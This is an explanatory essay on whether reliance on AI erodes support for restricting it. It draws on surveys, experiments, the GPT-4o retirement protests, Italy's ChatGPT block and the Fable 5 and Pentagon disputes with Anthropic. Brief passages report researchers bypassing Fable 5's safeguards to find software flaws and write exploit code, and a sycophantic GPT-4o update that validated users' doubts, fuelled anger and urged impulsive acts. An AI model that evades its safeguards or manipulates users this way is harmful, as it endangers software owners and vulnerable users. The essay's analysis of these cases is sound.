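Job applications may be the clearest case. When every applicant uses AI to polish a cover letter, employers get more good letters but have no more jobs to offer. A freelancer who uses AI to work twice as fast may gain at first, until her rivals do the same and clients cut their rates. But much of what AI does at work has nothing to do with outcompeting others. If an AI program writes up a nurse's notes correctly in half the time, she can spend longer with patients even if every other nurse has the same program.

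Some Americans may see AI this way. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Between 7% and 50% of respondents must therefore have held both views. Even they may not be in a trap. Someone who finds AI useful but worries that it will help hackers would not necessarily be better off if everyone quit, and might prefer better security.

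If AI is a collective trap, dependence would poorly predict how people vote. Users could refuse to give up AI on their own and still vote for a shared limit, as long as it covered the people they compete with. A ban at one university would leave its students competing with graduates from elsewhere who could still use AI, and a national ban would leave companies competing with foreign ones that could.

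A pause would not free anyone from an existing trap, because students would still have today's chatbots. But it could prevent a new round of competition in which everyone has to learn and pay for the next model because everyone else has. Similarly, most iPhone owners told Bursztyn and colleagues that they would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year.

### Assigning people to use ChatGPT

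In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) randomly assigned who would use AI, which avoided the selection effects that weaken the surveys. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age adults in Britain three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about AI and politics.

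People in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI was a serious threat to humanity and that the government should limit some forms of it. They were also more likely to say that people like them would benefit from AI. However, they were more supportive of government retraining programs, so using AI had not turned them against government action in general.

This is the best evidence that using AI can itself reduce support for limits. The effect is about the size of the 8-point gap between heavy users and non-users in the Annenberg survey, though the countries and questions differ. The result supports Elmore's view that a few good experiences make people more favorable toward AI and less willing to restrict it.

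The study isn't evidence about dependence, because the typical participant finished the whole survey in 28 minutes, which is too short a time to come to rely on a chatbot. The questions came straight after the tasks, so the effect might have worn off within days. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, but 23% said they never used it and only 30% used it weekly, so for many the experience was still fairly new. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) adds that the study took place before ChatGPT was well established in workplaces, and that people may feel more at risk as companies use AI more.

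Information alone can also shift opinion. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed some of 2,142 Americans positive messages about AI's effect on the environment, which lowered their support for regulating AI. Haslberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which information about the risks of new technology made people more supportive of slowing it down. A pleasant half hour with ChatGPT may affect opinion much as an advertisement does, and a bad news story could cancel the effect.

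A newer trial, *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, randomly assigns people to receive either practical lessons in using AI or information about its risks or opportunities, then measures their policy preferences. The lessons might lead people to use AI more, but the trial does not control who has access to AI.

### A trial that could settle the question

No one seems to have randomly given people access to AI for long enough that they came to depend on it, then measured their views on limits on AI. Researchers could recruit people who rarely use AI, randomly choose half of them to receive some training and a free one-year subscription to a good assistant, and give the other half something of equal value unrelated to AI.

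Participants would say how much they would want to be paid to go without AI for a month, knowing that the researchers might actually carry out the deal. They would answer this at the start and every few months afterwards, along with separate questions about withdrawing current AI, pausing the development of stronger AI and requiring safety tests. Because stating an opinion costs no money, the researchers could also give each person $10 to keep or to donate to a campaign for or against a pause.

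The subscriptions would have created dependence only if they raised the payment people wanted for giving AI up. If support for a pause also fell, that would be strong evidence for the claim that dependence weakens support for restricting AI. If people became more opposed only to having their existing AI tools withdrawn, loss aversion would be a better explanation. If support for a pause fell but people wanted no more money than before to give AI up, goodwill toward AI would be the more likely cause.

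The trial would need to be large, because many people would ignore a free subscription and many in the other group would use a free chatbot anyway. Suppose the subscription raised the share of heavy users from 30% to 60%, and heavy use lowered support for a pause by 8 points. The two groups would then differ by only 2.4 points (0.3 × 8). If about 65% of people supported a pause at the start, the researchers would need roughly 6,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Haslberger and colleagues had about 500 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of 8 or 9 points.

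After a year, the researchers could pay a random half of the new regular users to give up AI for a month, as the Facebook study did. If those users then wanted less money to give it up again, their dependence had been partly habit. Actually taking AI away would probably provoke a backlash if they came back angrier about the idea of a ban.

A person who goes without AI for a month while her colleagues keep using it might experience the loss very differently than if they all lost it together. Researchers could instead assign whole schools or offices to go without AI, which would also show whether people who would hate to give it up alone mind less when nobody around them has it.

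## When a company retired a model its users loved

OpenAI has twice removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although many people loved the model's warm, chatty style. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI reversed the first removal within days, after users protested. Six months later it removed the model for good, despite another wave of protest.

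ChatGPT stayed online both times, so users who lost one model could switch to another. OpenAI also made both decisions itself, whereas the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 followed US government controls. The case therefore can't show how voters would treat a government that took every chatbot away, but it does show what some dependent users did when they lost a model they cared about.

### One removal failed and the other held

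On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and dropped the older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) recorded that they disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of complaint on Reddit. Some users had lost a way of working they had built around a particular model. Others felt they had lost a companion, and in a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

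The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that every paying user had it back by August 12, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also said that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake.

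OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on January 29, 2026, and carried it out on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to newer models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since improved the newer models' personality, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Protesters called the 0.1% figure misleading because most ChatGPT users had free accounts and couldn't choose GPT-4o. They had a point, since if one user in twelve paid, as in late 2026, 0.1% of all users would be about 1.2% of paying users. Based on the protesters' estimate of about 800 million total users, 0.1% would be 800,000 people. But even 1.2% would mean that nearly everyone who could choose GPT-4o was using another model.

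A petition to keep the model had more than 21,000 signatures just after the retirement, according to La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026). By October it had 23,930, according to *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology site ITHome. OpenAI did not bring the model back.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Replacement | GPT-5, on its launch day | GPT-5.2, after changes to suit GPT-4o's fans |
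| Who lost GPT-4o | Most ChatGPT users | Paying users, the only ones who still had it |
| Posts with the hashtag #keep4o | A first peak | The highest peak |
| Result | Paying users got it back within days | It had not returned by October |

The second protest was louder than the first, but only the first succeeded. Before the second, OpenAI had given notice, improved the alternative and waited until few people used the old model. Any of these could explain why it didn't reverse its decision again.

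OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the company also kept GPT-4o in its API, which lets developers build its models into their own software. Firms that had built products on GPT-4o therefore had longer to adapt than people who chatted with it in the app. That extra time may be running out, since Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove the model from the API in January 2027.

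### What the protesters said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on the social network X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 13% of posts described instrumental dependence. One person, for example, had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, often in the language of mourning. Since 6% did both, about a third of the posts expressed at least one kind of dependence. Another 59% fit none of the ten themes.

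These percentages are shares of the 1,482 posts, which came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific posters could have shifted them. People who felt they had lost a friend also had more reason to post than those who had lost a handy tool, so the sample may exaggerate how common attachment was among GPT-4o's users.

Lai also examined why private grief turned into collective protest. He used a word search to find posts about losing a choice, and posts that mentioned rights, consent or having a say. Of the posts about losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The language of grief and friendship was about equally common in both groups. Among posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", 51.6% used the language of rights, but that was only 16 of 31 posts.

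The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) wrongly claimed that these numbers proved a user who loses a choice is twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai compared the wording of posts by people who were already taking part, so the numbers don't measure how likely anyone is to join. Both word lists also dealt with choice, so some of the link may come from people making the same complaint in two ways.

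Posting peaked in February even though the company gave 15 days' notice, which suggests that users weren't upset only about the lack of choice or warning. Many protesters thought two weeks broke Altman's promise of plenty of notice, but many also just wanted the model back.

Wu's study covers both removals. It includes 61,846 posts in 38 languages, written by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu sorted the posts with the help of GPT-4o mini, a small AI model. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% cited its conversational style, and 28% said that nothing else was an adequate substitute. Personal help, such as with work or study, or a history of working together was cited in 11%. In both studies, emotional reasons were more common than practical ones.

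Wu's percentages are provisional. When the study came out in August 2026, Wu had checked the AI's sorting of reasons against one person's on 200 posts, but had not yet checked its sorting of demands in the same way. The campaign may also have helped produce the data. A case file that the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent to OpenAI in May describes an analysis of exactly 61,846 posts from the same months.

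### Whether attachment closes the window for intervention

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) inferred from the August protest that once people become attached to an AI system, updating it, removing it or making it safer becomes politically or commercially damaging, so companies and regulators can intervene effectively only for a limited time. This is close to the claim that dependence makes AI impossible to restrain. Naito collected 150 posts from August 8 and 9, 2025, nearly all from X, and sorted them with the help of an AI model. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 58 (78%) expressed attachment to GPT-4o, as did 29 (38%) of the 76 English ones.

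Naito didn't measure anyone's opinion of a regulation, so the posts can't support a conclusion about regulators. They came from people who wrote about GPT-4o within two days of losing it, when feelings were probably strongest. Users who didn't mind the change or hadn't noticed it had little reason to post. The gap between the languages is too large to be chance, and Naito attributes it to culture, but it could also reflect differences in who uses X in each language.

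A researcher also has to compare an earlier time with a later one to show that a window is closing. Naito studied only 48 hours of posts because OpenAI kept changing GPT-5 without announcing it, so people posting a few weeks later might have been reacting to a different model. That reason is sensible, but such a short period can't show how long resistance lasts.

The February retirement is a better test of Naito's inference, and it contradicts the strong version. Many users were still attached to GPT-4o and protested more than before, but OpenAI removed it anyway. A weaker version fits the facts well. Naito expected companies to keep old models longer than they otherwise would, and the August protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. It also led OpenAI to make its newer models friendlier. OpenAI's second attempt was much like what Naito had recommended, a short period in which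 users could have both the old model and the new one.

Retiring GPT-4o in February was easier for OpenAI than restricting a popular chatbot would be for a government. Free users had already lost access to the model in August, and most subscribers had switched to other models by choice. If a third of ChatGPT's users had still been choosing GPT-4o every day, OpenAI might not have dared to retire it.

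### Whether the newer models really had less empathy

The warmth that people missed in GPT-4o could also be harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and lists emotional over-reliance among the risks.

Many protesters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and panic attacks. They ran each script five times on GPT-4o and on two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had an AI system score the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences are small enough to be due to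 chance.

The bigger changes were in safety. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting that someone was in danger, scoring 9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41. In the early part of a script about a child who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored only 3.6, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that it should have left to professionals, scoring 9.28 for safe advice to GPT-4o's 9.70.

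The protesters may still have been right that something was missing. Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-5-mini, a small model, but not GPT-5.2, to which most of ChatGPT's use had shifted. All the empathy scores were near the top of the scale, which left little room to distinguish good replies from excellent ones. The scripts also couldn't reproduce months of shared jokes and confidences, and users might miss a model they had that history with even if they found a new one equally kind.

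### Replika and changes that stop short of withdrawal

Users of Replika, an AI companion app, had gone through something similar in 2023, when the company removed erotic role-play. Research that Lai reviews found that users experienced the change as their companion's death. Many people who lost GPT-4o made the comparison themselves, according to Ynetnews' *Users mourn as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. But Replika's users could still open the app and talk to a companion with the same name. To someone emotionally attached to an AI, a change in its behavior can feel like losing it.

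Safety requirements could therefore provoke the same grief if they covered companions that people already use. OpenAI's safety measures caused such a dispute in September 2025, when the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to a different model during an emotional conversation, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. In Wu's study, 21% of posts containing a demand opposed this or other changes to the model's behavior. A requirement that applied only to new models would avoid the problem, because nobody would be attached to them yet.

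### Whom the protesters tried to persuade

The protesters mostly wanted action from OpenAI, not the government. Of the 27,560 posts in Wu's study that made a demand, 46% wanted the company to explain itself, apologize or take responsibility in some other way, and 42% wanted it to keep GPT-4o available or bring it back. Only 1.4% were in a catch-all category that included calls for legal or regulatory action. The true share of such calls may be higher, because Wu might have counted a call for a law on notice periods as a demand for a fair transition.

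Three days before the retirement, the movement issued a press release asking the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, and the Senate Banking Committee to investigate OpenAI for misleading its customers, but didn't ask them for a new law. It mainly demanded that OpenAI restore access to GPT-4o, apologize and release the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it on other computers. The movement said it would hold a mass cancellation of subscriptions if OpenAI refused.

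Campaigners also prepared a survey of 645 users for the justice departments of California and Delaware, but the case file describing the survey contains a request that OpenAI restore GPT-4o for paying users or offer it for an extra fee. Some users in China, where the government blocks ChatGPT, wrote to the investors Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* (2026). Other users gave up on persuading anyone and built their own versions of GPT-4o, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026).

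According to ITHome, the movement gradually asked for less. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called on OpenAI to release the model's weights, or at least promise not to delete them. One petition for the weights had only 472 signatures by October. When OpenAI announced in November that it would retire ChatGPT's older voice modes, users again petitioned the company, with *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026).

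Very little of this protest opposed limits on AI development. Longer notice periods and a duty to preserve old models would themselves limit what OpenAI could do. No study seems to have asked the protesters about a development pause, and some might have welcomed a break from new models replacing old ones. But the voice petition says its supporters don't want OpenAI to stop innovating, and the case file says much the same.

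### A small, intense group and a voting bloc

A group needs enough voters in the right places who would change their vote over a single issue to worry a politician. Even if all 23,930 people who signed the main petition had been American voters, they would have averaged 55 in each of the 435 congressional districts. Many probably couldn't vote in the United States, since the movement posted in 38 languages.

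The signers had little power as customers either. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and canceled, OpenAI would have lost about $5.7 million a year, a trivial sum for a company with tens of millions of subscribers.

The protesters cared intensely, which made them an exception to Olson's argument about large groups. About thirty of them held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters two weeks after the retirement, with hundreds of paper cranes. People who care that much can embarrass a company in the week of a big product launch, which may be why the protest worked in August. They can also donate, sue and persistently call a legislator's office, but caring more doesn't give them more votes.

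If a government withdrew every chatbot, far more people would feel strongly about it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey suggests that about 14 million American adults would refuse $500 to give up AI for a month, or about 32,000 in an average congressional district. Even a small fraction of them could decide a close election if they voted on the issue.

GPT-4o also had intense opponents. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o had emotionally manipulated its users, according to ITHome. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 (*Complaint*, 2026). A member of Congress who campaigned to bring the model back would have pleased perhaps a few dozen constituents and would have had to explain the decision to those families.

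## When governments cut off access to AI systems

When a government cuts off an AI system, officials have to take the blame, as no politician did when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Such cases are therefore a better test of whether dependence makes limits politically infeasible. Authorities in Italy and the United States cut off access at least three times between 2023 and 2026. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in the country for four weeks in 2023. In February 2026, the US government told its own agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. In June, it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut off two new Claude models worldwide.

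All three orders restricted the use of existing systems, and none stopped anyone from training stronger ones.

### Why Italy blocked ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT had a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to ITPro's *Italy's ChatGPT ban branded an "overreaction" by experts*, the regulator's main reasons were that it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model and that ChatGPT did not check users' ages.

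The order was based on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which lets regulators temporarily limit how a company uses personal data. The Garante's president issued it alone as an urgent measure, and the other members ratified it on April 8. Although the Garante did not order OpenAI to shut ChatGPT down, a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI therefore blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

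From March 31, ChatGPT was blocked in Italy. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool that runs on OpenAI's technology. Anyone could also try to get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

### What the block cost programmers

The block gave economists a natural experiment, an outside event that changes access for some people and so allows a before-and-after comparison. Because Italians did not choose to lose ChatGPT, this comparison avoids the selection effects that bias surveys of users and non-users.

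Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first results on April 20, while the block was still in force, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They studied 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France.

The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 24 of every 1,000 Italian programmers published a finished version of some software on a normal day, and 13 did so after the block. In Austria and France, the number rose from 20 to 21. The Italian number fell by 11 while the number elsewhere rose by 1, so the estimated effect is a drop of 12 per 1,000. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries, such as the approach of Easter.

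Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. The 50% figure is based on an estimated drop of 12 in 1,000 from an average of 24.

That headline overstated the result, because the 50% drop applied only to "releases" (finished versions that other people can install) by programmers who listed a company or other organization on their profile. Broader measures, such as the amount of code submitted, did not change significantly for these programmers or for the others. About 960 of the Italians listed an organization, so the drop amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release on each of two days. The margin of error spans drops of about 10% to about 90%.

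Kreitmeir and Raschky preferred releases as a measure, but they made eight comparisons for those two days and only this one was statistically significant. If the block had no effect, eight independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

Kreitmeir and Raschky had better evidence that people tried to evade Italy's block on ChatGPT. On the first working day, their index of Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 percentage points more than they would have expected without the block. Over the week, about 9% more people in Italy used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably lost time looking for a way back to ChatGPT, then returned to normal once they found one.

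Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced the first. They now had more than 36,000 users, including some in Spain, and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. Instead of releases, they measured whether each user did any productive work on GitHub that day and how much of their proposed code other people accepted. They also grouped programmers by experience rather than affiliation.

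With these changes, the overall drop in output disappeared. Programmers became about a third less likely to close "issues", the bug reports and requests filed about a piece of software, but few did this on any given day even before the block. Less experienced programmers became slightly more productive. Their chance of working on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their code. More experienced programmers worked about as much as before.

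An AI tool can hurt beginners who can't spot its mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and participants missed the errors 39% of the time. AI has become far better at programming since then, so beginners would probably lose more from a block on access today.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same block over a longer period and did find a drop in output. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. They matched Italian programmers with similar ones in the other two countries and counted new projects, code updates and proposed changes. Italians' output fell by 6.4% during the block. Among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks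 after ChatGPT came back. More experienced users showed no significant change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did slightly better without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues found that they did much worse. Output in Bonabi and colleagues' data had already fallen by about 8% in the first week, which weakens their suggestion that the other study's four days were too short to show the real effect. The teams also defined beginners differently, with Kreitmeir and Raschky including everyone who had joined since 2017, about half their sample. They measured whether people did any work at all, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much they did. It is unclear which difference matters most.

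The two studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban also disagree about which substitutes were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use Claude and Google's Bard, but Bonabi and colleagues checked the launch dates and found that neither chatbot had reached Europe yet. Bonabi and colleagues seem to be right, so the ban is a cleaner test of losing chatbots altogether than Kreitmeir and Raschky's account implies. Bonabi and colleagues also found little sign that programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, since output fell in the languages it supported as well as in those it didn't.

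The 6.4% fall in output is an average over all programmers, including those who never used ChatGPT. If only a third of them used it, the users' output would have fallen by about 19%. The average would also understate the effect of losing access because people who evaded the block with VPNs lost little.

The block affected financial analysts as well as programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the block, the analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts. Only four months after ChatGPT's launch, some professionals were therefore already using it enough for its absence to affect their work.

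### How Italians reacted, and how the block ended

*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) studied 15,005 Italian-language posts about ChatGPT on X from the six weeks around the block in Italy. An AI tool classified as negative 34% of posts from the week before the block, 61% of posts during it and 36% of posts from the week after ChatGPT returned.

Bolici and colleagues concluded that the block was unpopular, but their tool classified posts by tone, not by whether the writer supported the block. An angry post about OpenAI's handling of personal data could have counted as negative even if its writer supported the regulator. The study also relied on posts rather than a poll of Italians, and people who post about technology are more likely than most to miss a chatbot.

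The paper's closer reading of 750 posts is more informative. Only 152 made an argument about the block, with 100 opposing it and 52 supporting it. The most common objection, in 25 posts, was that the block was authoritarian, which someone could believe without ever having used ChatGPT. Others complained that Italy was falling behind technologically, or that blocking one company was pointless when so many others already had their data. Only 12 of the 100 critical posts were mainly about harm to businesses and innovation, including harm to people who had built ChatGPT into their work. Most of the opposition therefore had little to do with instrumental dependence.

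The Garante and OpenAI's leaders held a video meeting on April 5, and in letters over the next two days OpenAI asked the regulator to lift the order. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set the conditions for lifting it. OpenAI had to meet seven requirements by April 30, including explaining how it used people's data, letting them object to that use, and asking users in Italy for their age. It also had to produce a plan for checking ages properly and run an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned on April 28, after OpenAI addressed the regulator's concerns.

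The Garante used ChatGPT's withdrawal to obtain something close to safety requirements. The timing is consistent with public anger having pushed the regulator to negotiate, since about 71% of the posts in the study appeared between March 31 and April 10, the day before it offered its conditions. But OpenAI had offered to cooperate almost at once, and a regulator trying to escape public anger would have had little reason to keep ChatGPT offline until the company met seven demands.

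### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organizations working on defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government cited its national security powers and export control rules. These rules can treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

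The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it find weaknesses in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do the same. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but that this order did not meet that standard.

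On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organizations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned on July 1. Ordinary customers had gone without Fable 5 for 19 days.

Users lost little because Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout. A programmer who had used Fable 5 on June 11 could go back on June 13 to Claude Opus 4.8, which cost half as much, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Users also could not have built much around Fable 5 in three days, so the case is a weak test of dependence.

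The suspension is a little more informative about a development pause, because it put Anthropic's customers back roughly where they had been on June 8. Some of them may have felt Fable 5 was already theirs, since Anthropic had announced it, released it and included it in their subscriptions. But 19 days is much shorter than any pause campaigners want, and customers could expect the model to return.

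The order disrupted some businesses. Vercel, a company that gives developers access to many AI models, had to remove Fable 5 and told customers it didn't know whether the model would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might also need to control internal tools that automatically sent requests to a restricted model, because foreign employees or contractors could be using the model indirectly. No one seems to have published an estimate of what businesses lost.

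Subscribers lost part of an introductory offer. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in paid plans at no extra charge for two weeks, until June 22. Subscribers got about three days before the order, then another week in July when they could use only half of their weekly limit on Fable 5. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* described the change as a worse deal for customers.

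The settlement had a more lasting downside. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computer systems, a use that a government worried about cyberattacks would want to encourage.

There seems to be no published poll on whether Americans supported the suspension or even noticed it. The government gave security reasons for lifting it. The Commerce Department ended its license requirement after Anthropic made several security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The company promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models, tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards,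 and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and investors might have hesitated to buy into a company whose products the government could switch off at any time. Anthropic had earlier resisted the administration's requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, which suggests that the order accomplished something persuasion had not.

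### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In the Pentagon case, the government itself depended on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the US military relied heavily on Anthropic's software. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and many staff preferred it because it was easy to use.

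Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to remove the limits. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* explains that on February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) describes this as a penalty the government usually reserves for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei.

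The legal basis was disputed from the start. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic assumed he was relying on a law about military supply chains, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and argued that it covered only the use of Claude in military contracts, not the rest of a contractor's business. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) adds that some senators called the government's position "incoherent and extreme". The wider ban does not seem to have taken effect. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, and they were offering Fable 5 to their customers when it came out in June.

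The general public kept its access to Claude. Federal employees and the staff of military contractors stood to lose theirs, but did not lose it immediately. CBS News, citing two sources, reported that the military used Claude in its strikes on Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. A source also told CBS that the formal designation, which Anthropic received in early March, gave no timeline for removing Claude.

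The government called Anthropic a security risk and then kept using its AI in a war. The six-month phase-out is better evidence of dependence than this wartime use, because it shows that officials expected the replacement to take time. A military would probably avoid changing any important software in the first days of a war, even if it could manage without it.

Estimates of how long the Pentagon would take to replace Claude varied with what they included. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that installing a different model on a classified network takes minutes, but that retraining people who rely on Claude takes much longer. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the transition could take more than a month, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers*. This is the kind of lock-in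 Arthur described, in which switching is hard less because of the technology than because of what its users have learned.

The government does not seem to have published a figure for the cost of replacing Claude. The $200 million contract at risk in the dispute is what Anthropic could lose, not what taxpayers would pay for the switch. Two things made the switch cheaper. OpenAI had signed its own agreement for classified work, and Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at a nominal price until the military had finished moving, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

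The Pentagon was willing to give up Claude, its favorite AI system, but it never considered giving up AI. It depended more on having a capable model than on having Claude, much as a subscriber who switches chatbots still depends on chatbots. It would have found a limit covering every model much harder to accept.

The dispute also began because the Pentagon rejected a limit on AI. Fortune (2026) quotes the Pentagon's complaint that a vendor was "restricting the lawful use of a critical capability". Officials who see AI as critical to their own work may resist limits without any pressure from voters, as the idea of governmental dependence predicts. But the military might have rejected Anthropic's conditions even if it had hardly used Claude, because it objects in principle to a company deciding what the military may do.

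The break was also incomplete. Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court, but by July Bove described relations between the company and the government as an uneasy truce. Federal agencies were among the organizations that the government allowed to use Mythos 5 in June, four months after Trump had told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The government apparently made exceptions because it wanted the model's ability to find security flaws.

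### Which costs fell on voters

| Cost | Who paid | Could they punish the officials responsible by voting? |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks without ChatGPT | People in Italy | Not directly, because the Garante is independent |
| 19 days without Fable 5 | Anthropic's customers worldwide | Only those who were American voters |
| More harmless requests blocked after Fable 5 returned | Mainly programmers | Only those who were American voters |
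| Replacing Claude in the government | Federal staff and taxpayers | Yes, but few taxpayers would notice |
| A $200 million contract at risk | Anthropic | No, though it could sue or lobby |

Of the three blocks, only Italy's took chatbots away from the general public, and an independent regulator imposed it. That fits Culpepper and Thelen's view that such regulators are less exposed to users' anger. An elected government might have hesitated, especially if it expected the block to last.

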